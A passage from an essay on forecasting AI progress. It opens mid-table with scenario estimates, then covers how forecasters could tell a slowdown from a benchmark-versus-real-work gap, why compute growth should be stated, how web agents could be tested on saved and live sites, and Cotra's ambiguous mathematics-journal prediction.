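| Steady growth | 400 hours | 80% |
| Acceleration | 580 hours | 84% |
| Slowdown to a doubling every seven months | 130 hours | 60% |
| The trend says little about real work | 400 hours | 53% |

These two measurements would help forecasters tell a slowdown from a gap between benchmarks and real work, which look similar in the last column but differ in the first. Steady growth and acceleration would still be too close together in late 2027 to tell apart this way. To separate those, forecasters could predict whether the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise faster in 2027 than in 2026, or wait until late 2028.

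People who expect a slowdown should also state how fast they expect compute to grow. Otherwise, a slowdown could be taken as evidence of either a compute shortage or the end of cheap reinforcement learning.

Web agents need their own forecasts, based on saved copies of websites with a measured human time for every task. A second set of forecasts, on live sites, would show how much it matters when sites block agents or are redesigned. Forecasts also need careful wording. In January, Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls deciding that this prediction had clearly failed, then finding the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.
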